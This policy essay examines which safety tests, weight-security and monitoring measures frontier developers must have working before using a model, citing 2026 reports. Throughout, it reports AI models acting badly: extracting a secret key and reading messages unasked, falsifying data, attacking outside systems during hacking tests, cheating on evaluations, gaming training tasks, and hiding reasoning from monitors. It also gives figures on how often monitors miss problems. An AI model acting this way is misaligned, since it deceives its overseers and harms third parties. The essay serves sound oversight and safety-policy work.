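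Assuming the worst about a model works only if the developer has safeguards for the worst case. OpenAI did not treat Astra as Critical for biology because it scored below the warning level on all four current tests. OpenAI calls some of those levels preliminary, and it set one after internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts. A developer without Critical safeguards would have a much weaker case for postponing the studies used to decide whether a model is Critical.

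Testing can also cause harm. In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that its AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during a hacking test. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened restrictions on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reviewed how it designed them. A developer needs protections like these before its first dangerous-capability test.

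### Safeguards that nobody has attacked

A developer cannot rely on a filter until someone has tried to get past it. Developers should therefore finish testing each safeguard before the people it is meant to stop can use the model. For most misuse safeguards, that means before public release, but a safeguard against the model's own misbehaviour has to work before staff use the model.

Red-teaming has no natural end, because attackers keep inventing methods. A requirement to finish it before a model is used must therefore set a fixed amount of testing and a pass mark, such as catching 95% of 1,000 new staged attacks. Without both, a company can stop testing whenever the launch date arrives, or critics can keep demanding another round.

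OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models in a limited preview and continued testing the safeguards during it. It had already used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At full release, it planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking and biology abilities for trusted defenders. This order is reasonable because more people gained access only after more testing. But the hours measure only effort, and a search that long could still miss a jailbreak that a criminal later finds.

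### Models held inside the labs

Alignment assessments test whether a model acts as its developer intends. They matter before internal use because a company's own agents may have access to its code, servers and passwords. In one simulated task, an OpenAI employee asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key and used it to read messages without asking.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes blocking alignment tests. The company also initially restricted access to Astra before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. This approach is stricter than Anthropic's former goal, which allowed temporary internal use before an alignment audit was complete.

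In November, Mills reported for Axios that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared executives would choose profits over safety.

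An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to know how widely their colleagues share their fears. But people at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If the companies do so, tests required only before public release would never apply to the most dangerous models, leaving only the tests before internal use.

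### Three days for an outside tester

The EU's Code of Practice gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most kinds of outside evaluation, but testers usually get less. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) lists the periods that companies and testers had disclosed up to April 2026. An AI model did much of the research and a person spot-checked it, so the list may contain errors. The last two rows below come from OpenAI's system card and METR's (2026) summary of its work on Claude Opus 5.5.

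| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

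Short testing periods can leave the main question unanswered. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. OpenAI released Astra although AISI had not completed its tests of how well people can monitor the model when it works as an agent.

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain that longer testing periods let testers design new experiments, fix faulty ones and repeat the rest. Longer periods also take up company staff time and may delay release. Charnock and colleagues suggest deeper access for a large jump in ability, but say basic access may be enough for a minor update. A developer can also reduce the delay by giving testers a nearly finished model while it continues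 its own tests.

Requiring outside testing before a model is used works only if testers can get the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers still decide whether to grant access, which rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

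Politics may have been part of the reason. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with AISI before release, then reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A rule that accepts any qualified independent tester would be harder to disrupt than one that names a single institute.

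Testers also need the freedom to publish. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's evaluators at Anthropic have employee-level access, but for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

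Some secrecy is reasonable, since Anthropic wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. At a minimum, a tester should be able to say publicly whether it had enough time and access to answer the question. If it lacked either, the developer should not count the evaluation as finished.

### Effects on users and written reports

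Tests before release cannot show how a year of daily use affects people. OpenAI checks whether Astra encourages emotional reliance in conversations with teenagers, which is a sensible test to finish before release. But good answers in test conversations do not show whether a teenager will see friends less often after six months with the model.

Waiting years for that result would keep a useful product from everyone, and most of the possible harms develop slowly enough for a company to respond. The study can therefore finish after release, but it should start before, as confirmatory drug trials now generally must. The company could give randomly chosen volunteers access a few months earlier than others and compare the two groups. That comparison is much harder once everybody has the model. The company should decide in advance which features it will restrict if the first results are bad.

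Written reports can also be split. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short safety report, about three weeks later. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether Google's tests were unfinished or just not written up yet.

OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of release. Six days later it added detail on the limits of its alignment tests, and after 19 days it corrected some health results because it had set up a test wrongly. Changes like these are a good reason to let developers update a report after release, but they don't justify withholding the main results, which the people approving the release must already have.

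A page or two would be enough at first. It should list each required test, its result, any unfinished work and the reason for going ahead. METR's template allows two weeks after deployment for the full report, and the EU Code allows a little longer. A developer should write a similar page before it uses a model widely inside the company, even if only its board and outside testers read it.

### When a model recognises the test

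A finished evaluation can still produce a wrong result if the model detects that it is being tested. The model may behave better than it would in real use, or it may take risks because it treats the situation as unreal.

Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the model often mentioned being evaluated and Apollo had only three days of access. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 51% at the highest.

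AISI gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it did so in two of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so it might have been more careful with real targets. This is only limited reassurance, because in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting.

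Cheating can also make tests of ability unreliable. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how many hours the task would take a skilled human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden answers. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

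METR still judged from other test scores and the general trend that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Such indirect evidence is weaker when a model is near a threshold, and the problem seems to be growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulated workspace, and looked for serious misbehaviour. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. An AI judge shown a simulated and a real version mistook the simulated one for the real one 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

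Even so, Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.8% in the original records. The difference between the models remained when OpenAI removed cases where either model showed such signs, which is encouraging, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about internal use rather than a direct measure of how safely Astra will behave with customers. At the same rate, a million similar tasks would still produce about 630 serious flags.

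Despite these findings, a bad result is still a reason for a developer to stop and investigate, but a good result deserves less weight if the model recognized the test. OpenAI suggests treating such results like those from a test that was in the model's training data. A gate could likewise count an evaluation as unfinished if signs of recognition exceed a set level.

A very capable model might always recognise the test and so never be cleared for use. Developers would then need evidence that does not depend on fooling the model, such as records of its behaviour during training and of incidents in internal use. METR thinks that ordinary testing before release cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to avoid detection, because this requires deep access to internal systems. It found Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could catch worse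 behaviour. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining internal incidents and whether training may have hidden signs of more serious problems.

### What staged release can teach

Supporters of staged release argue that some problems appear only in real use. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it, while a preview covering 100,000 tasks would produce about ten examples on average. Real users also bring long projects and strange requests that testers did not think of. Because their requests are not tests, the model cannot detect a test and change its behaviour.

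After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal deployment and turned the failures into new tests. It found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in later use. Early access can also help the public. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so withholding it would have denied defenders a useful tool.

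This is a strong argument for deferring the search for rare mistakes, and some tests of usefulness and new kinds of misuse, while access is limited. It is much weaker for tests that decide whether limited access is safe. Before granting that access, a developer needs to know whether the model can break out of its environment, whether its safeguards work against the people who will get it, and whether it tends to take irreversible harmful actions. Limiting access to fifty trustworthy customers does not make a model safe if the danger comes from the model itself.

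The first stage must also last long enough for the developer to find a rare failure, understand it and test a fix. OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to extend it to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. That schedule leaves little time to do so. Anthropic's wait ends after a fixed 14 days. A better rule would set a minimum number of monitored tasks and require staff to investigate every serious incident before access widens. A developer can also withdraw a preview more easily than a general release.

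## Security and monitoring: which protections must be working before a model is used

Staged release depends on security and monitoring that already work on the first day. A developer that finds a problem during a limited preview can withdraw the model from its customers, but it can't withdraw stolen weights, and it may never find the problem if nobody is monitoring the preview.

### RAND's five security levels

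The usual scale for securing model weights comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND defines each level by the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | A student trying out free hacking tools |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | A hacker who tries many companies and skips the well-defended ones |
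| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | An employee whom a gang has bribed |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | An intelligence service with many other targets |
| 5 | The same hackers when this company is their top priority | A long operation using methods that outside experts don't know about |

A company can do much of the work for the lower levels in months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide push, begun in early April, in which the company cut the number of accounts with standing access to the weights and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. Most of the teams it had reassigned met their targets by early summer. The push still came late, because Anthropic had been training Claude Mythos Preview since at least February, and this was the model it thought well-resourced attackers would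 want.

Reaching Security Level 5 takes years. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* concentrates on measures that a company must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level. IFP, the think tank that published the proposal, describes two to three years of coordination among the White House, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others, a timeline that seems optimistic for so many departments.

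Current protections fall well short of this. According to a security blogger's analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security to stop criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. It has excluded sophisticated insiders since 2025, and it also excludes state hackers who use previously unknown flaws. This is probably near RAND's security level 3 against outsiders and lower against skilled employees.

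### A theft during a six-month plan

By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A thief also avoids most of the expense of building a model. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

Suppose a developer has not finished its protections against model theft, and the gap creates a 2% chance of theft each month. The developer promises to close the gap within six months. If this takes the full six months, the chance of theft during that time is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%.

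If the developer finishes on time, the monthly chance of theft may fall almost to zero in month seven. But in roughly one case in nine, somebody will already have stolen the weights, and closing the gap won't reverse that. If the deadline slips by another six months, the chance of theft reaches about 22%. An interim measure that cut the monthly chance to 0.5% would reduce the six-month figure to about 3%, so it would help much more than a promise to work faster.

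The risk of model theft may also rise while security fixes are pending. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects theft to become harder to prevent as it adds data centres with uneven security and as attackers get better AI. It also expects more attempts, because it is closing the easier ways to use a model without safeguards.

The 2% is the weakest part of the example, because no developer publishes such a figure and a company might not notice a theft. If the true chance were 0.1% a month, six months would add only about 0.6%. A developer could reasonably accept that for a model that would do modest harm if stolen, but 0.6% is still a lot for a model that could help a gang shut down hospitals.

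Unauthorized access to a model is usually less serious than theft of its weights, because the developer can cut off access, but a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights.

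### Which security measures can wait

Measures that prevent, slow or reveal the copying of a model's weights should be working before training begins, because training produces the weights. Other measures can follow under a plan with deadlines.

| Measure | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access control, including approval by two people | Before training | Most employees never need to read the weights directly |
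| Limits on copying | Before training | They give staff time to stop a theft |
| Logs of access, with alerts to someone on duty | Before training | Nobody can reconstruct records that the company never kept |
| A test of these controls by people who did not build them | Before training | Controls often have faults that their builders miss |
| Formal certification | Within months | The certificate itself does not stop a thief |
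| Remaining policies and paperwork | Within months | Gaps here rarely let anyone copy the weights |
| Hardening against the strongest state hackers | Over years, starting now | Buildings and special hardware take that long |

Limits on outbound traffic slow the theft of a model's weights because the files are so large. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in less than half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the company limits outbound traffic from the systems that hold them to 10 megabits a second, the same copy takes more than 18 days. The model's answers are mostly text, which needs far less capacity, so customers might hardly notice the limit. But the delay helps only if an alert reaches somebody who can cut the connection, so the company should not defer the alerts even if the limit is in place.

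The August report lists ten controls on Anthropic's weights, including bandwidth limits, two-person approval, hardware security keys and central monitoring for unusual activity. The company redacted caveats on six of them. It has a good reason to keep the caveats from attackers, but an outside assessor would need to see them, because a control with a large exception may not be good enough to count as working.

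Certification is the hardest requirement to classify as deferrable or not. An outside check is very important, as the defence contractors' record shows, but a certificate can take months and assessors may be scarce. A short practical test would meet most of the need for an outside check. For example, outsiders could place a dummy file the size of the model's weights on the same systems, try to copy it out, and see whether the controls stop them and how soon anyone responds. If they succeed in copying it, training should wait. The full certificate can follow by a fixed date.

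Knowledge of how to build a model can leak even if the model's weights are protected. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways this can happen, and some of the knowledge can be passed on in a brief conversation. A company can limit who learns its methods, but preventing these leaks is a poor choice for a strict requirement before a model is used, because nobody can test whether an employee will talk.

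### Would a gate at level 5 stop all development?

Theft of a model by a foreign intelligence service is as irreversible as theft by a gang, which is an argument for requiring level 5 before anyone trains another frontier model. But Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently stop state attackers who use new methods, so nobody could comply. The requirement would therefore stop every frontier developer it covered, probably for years, while developers in countries without the rule carried on.

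People who would welcome a general pause should argue for one directly, because a pause raises questions that a security standard can't settle, such as how to get other countries to join.

For today's models, the objection is mostly right. Stealing a frontier model would give a criminal gang abilities it would otherwise never have, because it cannot train one itself. A leading state with its own AI industry may gain only some months of progress. Protecting against criminals and insiders therefore probably reduces the danger more for the same effort. This reasoning is weaker for states that are far behind, and a few months could matter a lot in a war.

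The objection does not justify delaying level 5 indefinitely. A developer could be required to start the work first, as drug companies now generally are with confirmatory trials. Before training its next frontier model, it would have to show that it has a site, ordered hardware and hired staff for level 5. It should also name in advance an ability, such as fully automating AI research, that it will not go beyond without level 5. If its models reach that ability before level 5 is in place, it would have to stop until it is.

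### What monitoring has to do

Monitoring covers several jobs, which different teams often do:

- Misuse monitoring looks for customers who are trying to do harm with the model.
- Internal monitoring looks for harmful behaviour by the model itself while staff train, test or use it.
- Incident response is the work of investigating an alert and deciding what to do.
- Shutdown is the ability to stop a task, cut off a customer or switch off the model everywhere.

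A developer needs all of these protections working at the same time. Even an excellent detector doesn't help if its alerts go to an inbox that nobody reads over the weekend, and a fast response team can't respond to an incident it never hears about.

### Eleven months without biological filters

Misuse monitoring catches some people. Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which it observed hackers and others abusing its models. But these cases don't show how many people went undetected, so they are weak evidence of how reliable the monitoring is.

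Anthropic's most informative disclosure about reliability is that its bioweapon filters were off for contractors who rated its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not block dangerous biology requests on the route these contractors used. Only the firms that supplied the roughly 50,000 contractors had vetted them.

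The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so staff had no warning. Anthropic later used a model to review the transcripts it had kept. The model flagged 62 that were not deliberate red-teaming, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. Anthropic also argues that making real progress on a biological weapon would take weeks of repeated help. This is fairly reassuring about the outcome, though the review could have missed something.

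The gap began in the month Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections, so they did not cover every route to its models. A developer should test its filters on each route before launch and keep testing them afterward. It could send a known forbidden request through every route each day and confirm that the filter blocks and records it. This check would probably have found the gap within a day.

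Some misuse shows up only across many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic says it has caught several attacks on its customers by looking across requests, and it plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. Customers who now pay for immediate deletion may object, and a hospital or law firm has good reasons to. But a developer can run a better detector over old records only if it has kept them. Logging should therefore work at launch, while the analysis can improve later.

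### Monitoring models inside the company

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors internal use, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes much of the detail. Automated monitors review records of what models did. Coverage ranges from all of some kinds of agent work to well under 1% of other traffic. About half of the text from agents in common use reaches a more thorough monitor at some point. Researchers then read about 50 of the most worrying cases each week.

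A second filter makes that workload possible by cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185. Without it, staff might have to read more than 9,000 cases a week. But in two of Anthropic's tests, the filter also discarded most of the real problems. A company can tolerate this when a behaviour is common, because some examples will still reach a person.

Sampling has the same limitation. If a monitor reviews one record in 100, it has about a 95% chance of seeing a bad behavior that appears in 300 tasks, but only a 1% chance of seeing one that appears once. Preventing a single irreversible action requires a control that blocks it beforehand.

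In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and raised the estimate out of caution, but the incidents also exposed a gap in its monitoring.

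During hacking tests, Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The models ran in another company's test environment, which was connected to the internet by mistake. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic began a large review only after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. The review found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that this first search missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

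Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further incidents of similar severity. The search was thorough, and it was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. But Mowshowitz fairly objects to the company's confidence that it would notice a model behaving badly, since it didn't notice these incidents until another company's breach made it look.

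In another case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted many other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without records. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

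Before the incidents, Anthropic mostly reviewed samples of transcripts after tests, though it watched some high-risk tests live. Now, if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access during a test, a filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The summer's pause in hacking tests lasted until this and other protections were in place. It therefore worked as a hard gate on internal use, though Anthropic imposed it only after the harm.

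Anthropic also concedes that its pre-release checks had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe. A developer should therefore not accept weaker monitoring because a model did well in its evaluations.

Outsiders have checked little of this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could judge Anthropic's reasoning but not whether the monitors worked as the company described. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing.

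### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

A newer kind of monitor checks the calculations inside a model, which researchers study in a field called interpretability, as well as the text it produces. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate some of its internal activity into readable text, which could help staff notice a harmful aim that the model never writes down.

Tools like this seem better suited to a second line of defence than to a developer's required minimum, at least until tests show how often they miss problems. A developer can add and improve them after launch. A monitor that misses half of all problems still helps if it catches some that the main monitor would miss.

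### From an alert to a shutdown

Several failures in 2026 happened after someone had seen a warning. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic that, according to OpenAI's own report, an OpenAI team noticed in late May that its models were communicating without authorisation, but nobody escalated it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. At Anthropic, automated checks flagged faulty training tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

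More detectors would not have helped much in either case. Each serious alert needs a named person on duty, a time limit, and a default action if the person can't resolve it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts about Astra has these features. The person on duty should be able to act without asking an executive, especially overnight.

Switching a model off is harder once people depend on it. A developer can make this easier by keeping an older, safer model ready to take over. It should practise the switch before launch, including stopping every agent the model has started. Saved versions of a model also help during training. In February, Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview gaming its training tasks, went back to a version from three days earlier, and changed the tasks before continuing.

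### How long a monitor may be out of service

Even good monitoring breaks down. Nuclear engineers use a formula to calculate the added risk while a pump is out of service, and the same formula can help a developer decide how much time to allow for repairing its monitoring.

Suppose customers make 20 serious attempts a week to misuse a model, and a monitor stops 90% of them. In a normal week two attempts get through, but without the monitor all 20 do. If the repair takes 30 days, the outage adds:

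(20 − 2) × 30 ÷ 7 ≈ 77 successful attempts

The developer could restrict the riskiest abilities to vetted customers in the meantime. If this cut attempts by 80%, four a week would remain. All four would get through, which is two more than usual:

(4 − 2) × 30 ÷ 7 ≈ 9 successful attempts

The developer can also work out the deadline from the risk it will accept. If it allows one outage to add at most five successful attempts, it has just under two days for the repair with no interim limit and about two and a half weeks with one. A limit that cut attempts by 90% would bring successful attempts back to the usual two a week, and the repair could then take as long as necessary.

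An outage that nobody notices is far worse. At the same rates, 11 months without the monitor would add about 860 successful attempts. A faster repair would prevent few of them, but the daily test of every route would prevent almost all.

The formula treats all successful attempts as equally harmful, which suits ordinary fraud better than biological weapons. If one success could kill thousands of people, the developer should block the dangerous subject as soon as the filter fails. It can automate this by having the system refuse such requests whenever the filter does not respond. Some students and researchers would lose useful answers for a few hours, but most can wait.

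### What must work on launch day

For internal use, launch day is the first day that staff use the model for ordinary work.

| Function | Must work at launch | May improve later | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Access control, copying limits, logs and alerts | Certification, paperwork, hardening against state hackers | Disconnect the affected systems until staff have repaired them |
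| Misuse monitoring | Filters that meet a set pass mark on every route, with logs | False-alarm rates, detection across many requests | Restrict access at once, and end it when the added risk reaches the preset limit |
| Internal monitoring | Live blocking for agents that can reach sensitive systems, and logs of all agent use | The share of logs that monitors review, interpretability tools | Pause those agents immediately |
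| Incident response | A person on duty with the power to act, and a time limit for each alert | Speed and depth of investigations | Treat all unreviewed alerts as real |
| Shutdown | A rehearsed way to stop a task, a customer or the whole model | Smoother transfer to an older model | Stop using the model until it works |

Before launch, a developer can use staged attacks to set a minimum accuracy for its monitor. It can learn from the first customers' use only if logging is already running. Developers who favour flexibility can reasonably say that nobody can perfect a monitor without real traffic, since a filter tuned on staged attacks will block some innocent requests and miss some harmful ones. This is a good reason to open access in stages and let accuracy improve over time.

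Automatic limits could also cut off people who need the service. If a hospital uses the model to defend its network, ending access because of a broken filter could leave it exposed to attack. The developer could move the hospital to an older model, or keep access open only for customers it has already vetted. It should list those customers before an outage, when there is time to check them.

The shutdown entry is the strictest because the developer will rely on stopping the model if the other protections fail. If a team discovers during a drill that it can't stop all the agents, it has found a serious fault with little harm done, and it should repair that fault before anyone gives those agents more work.
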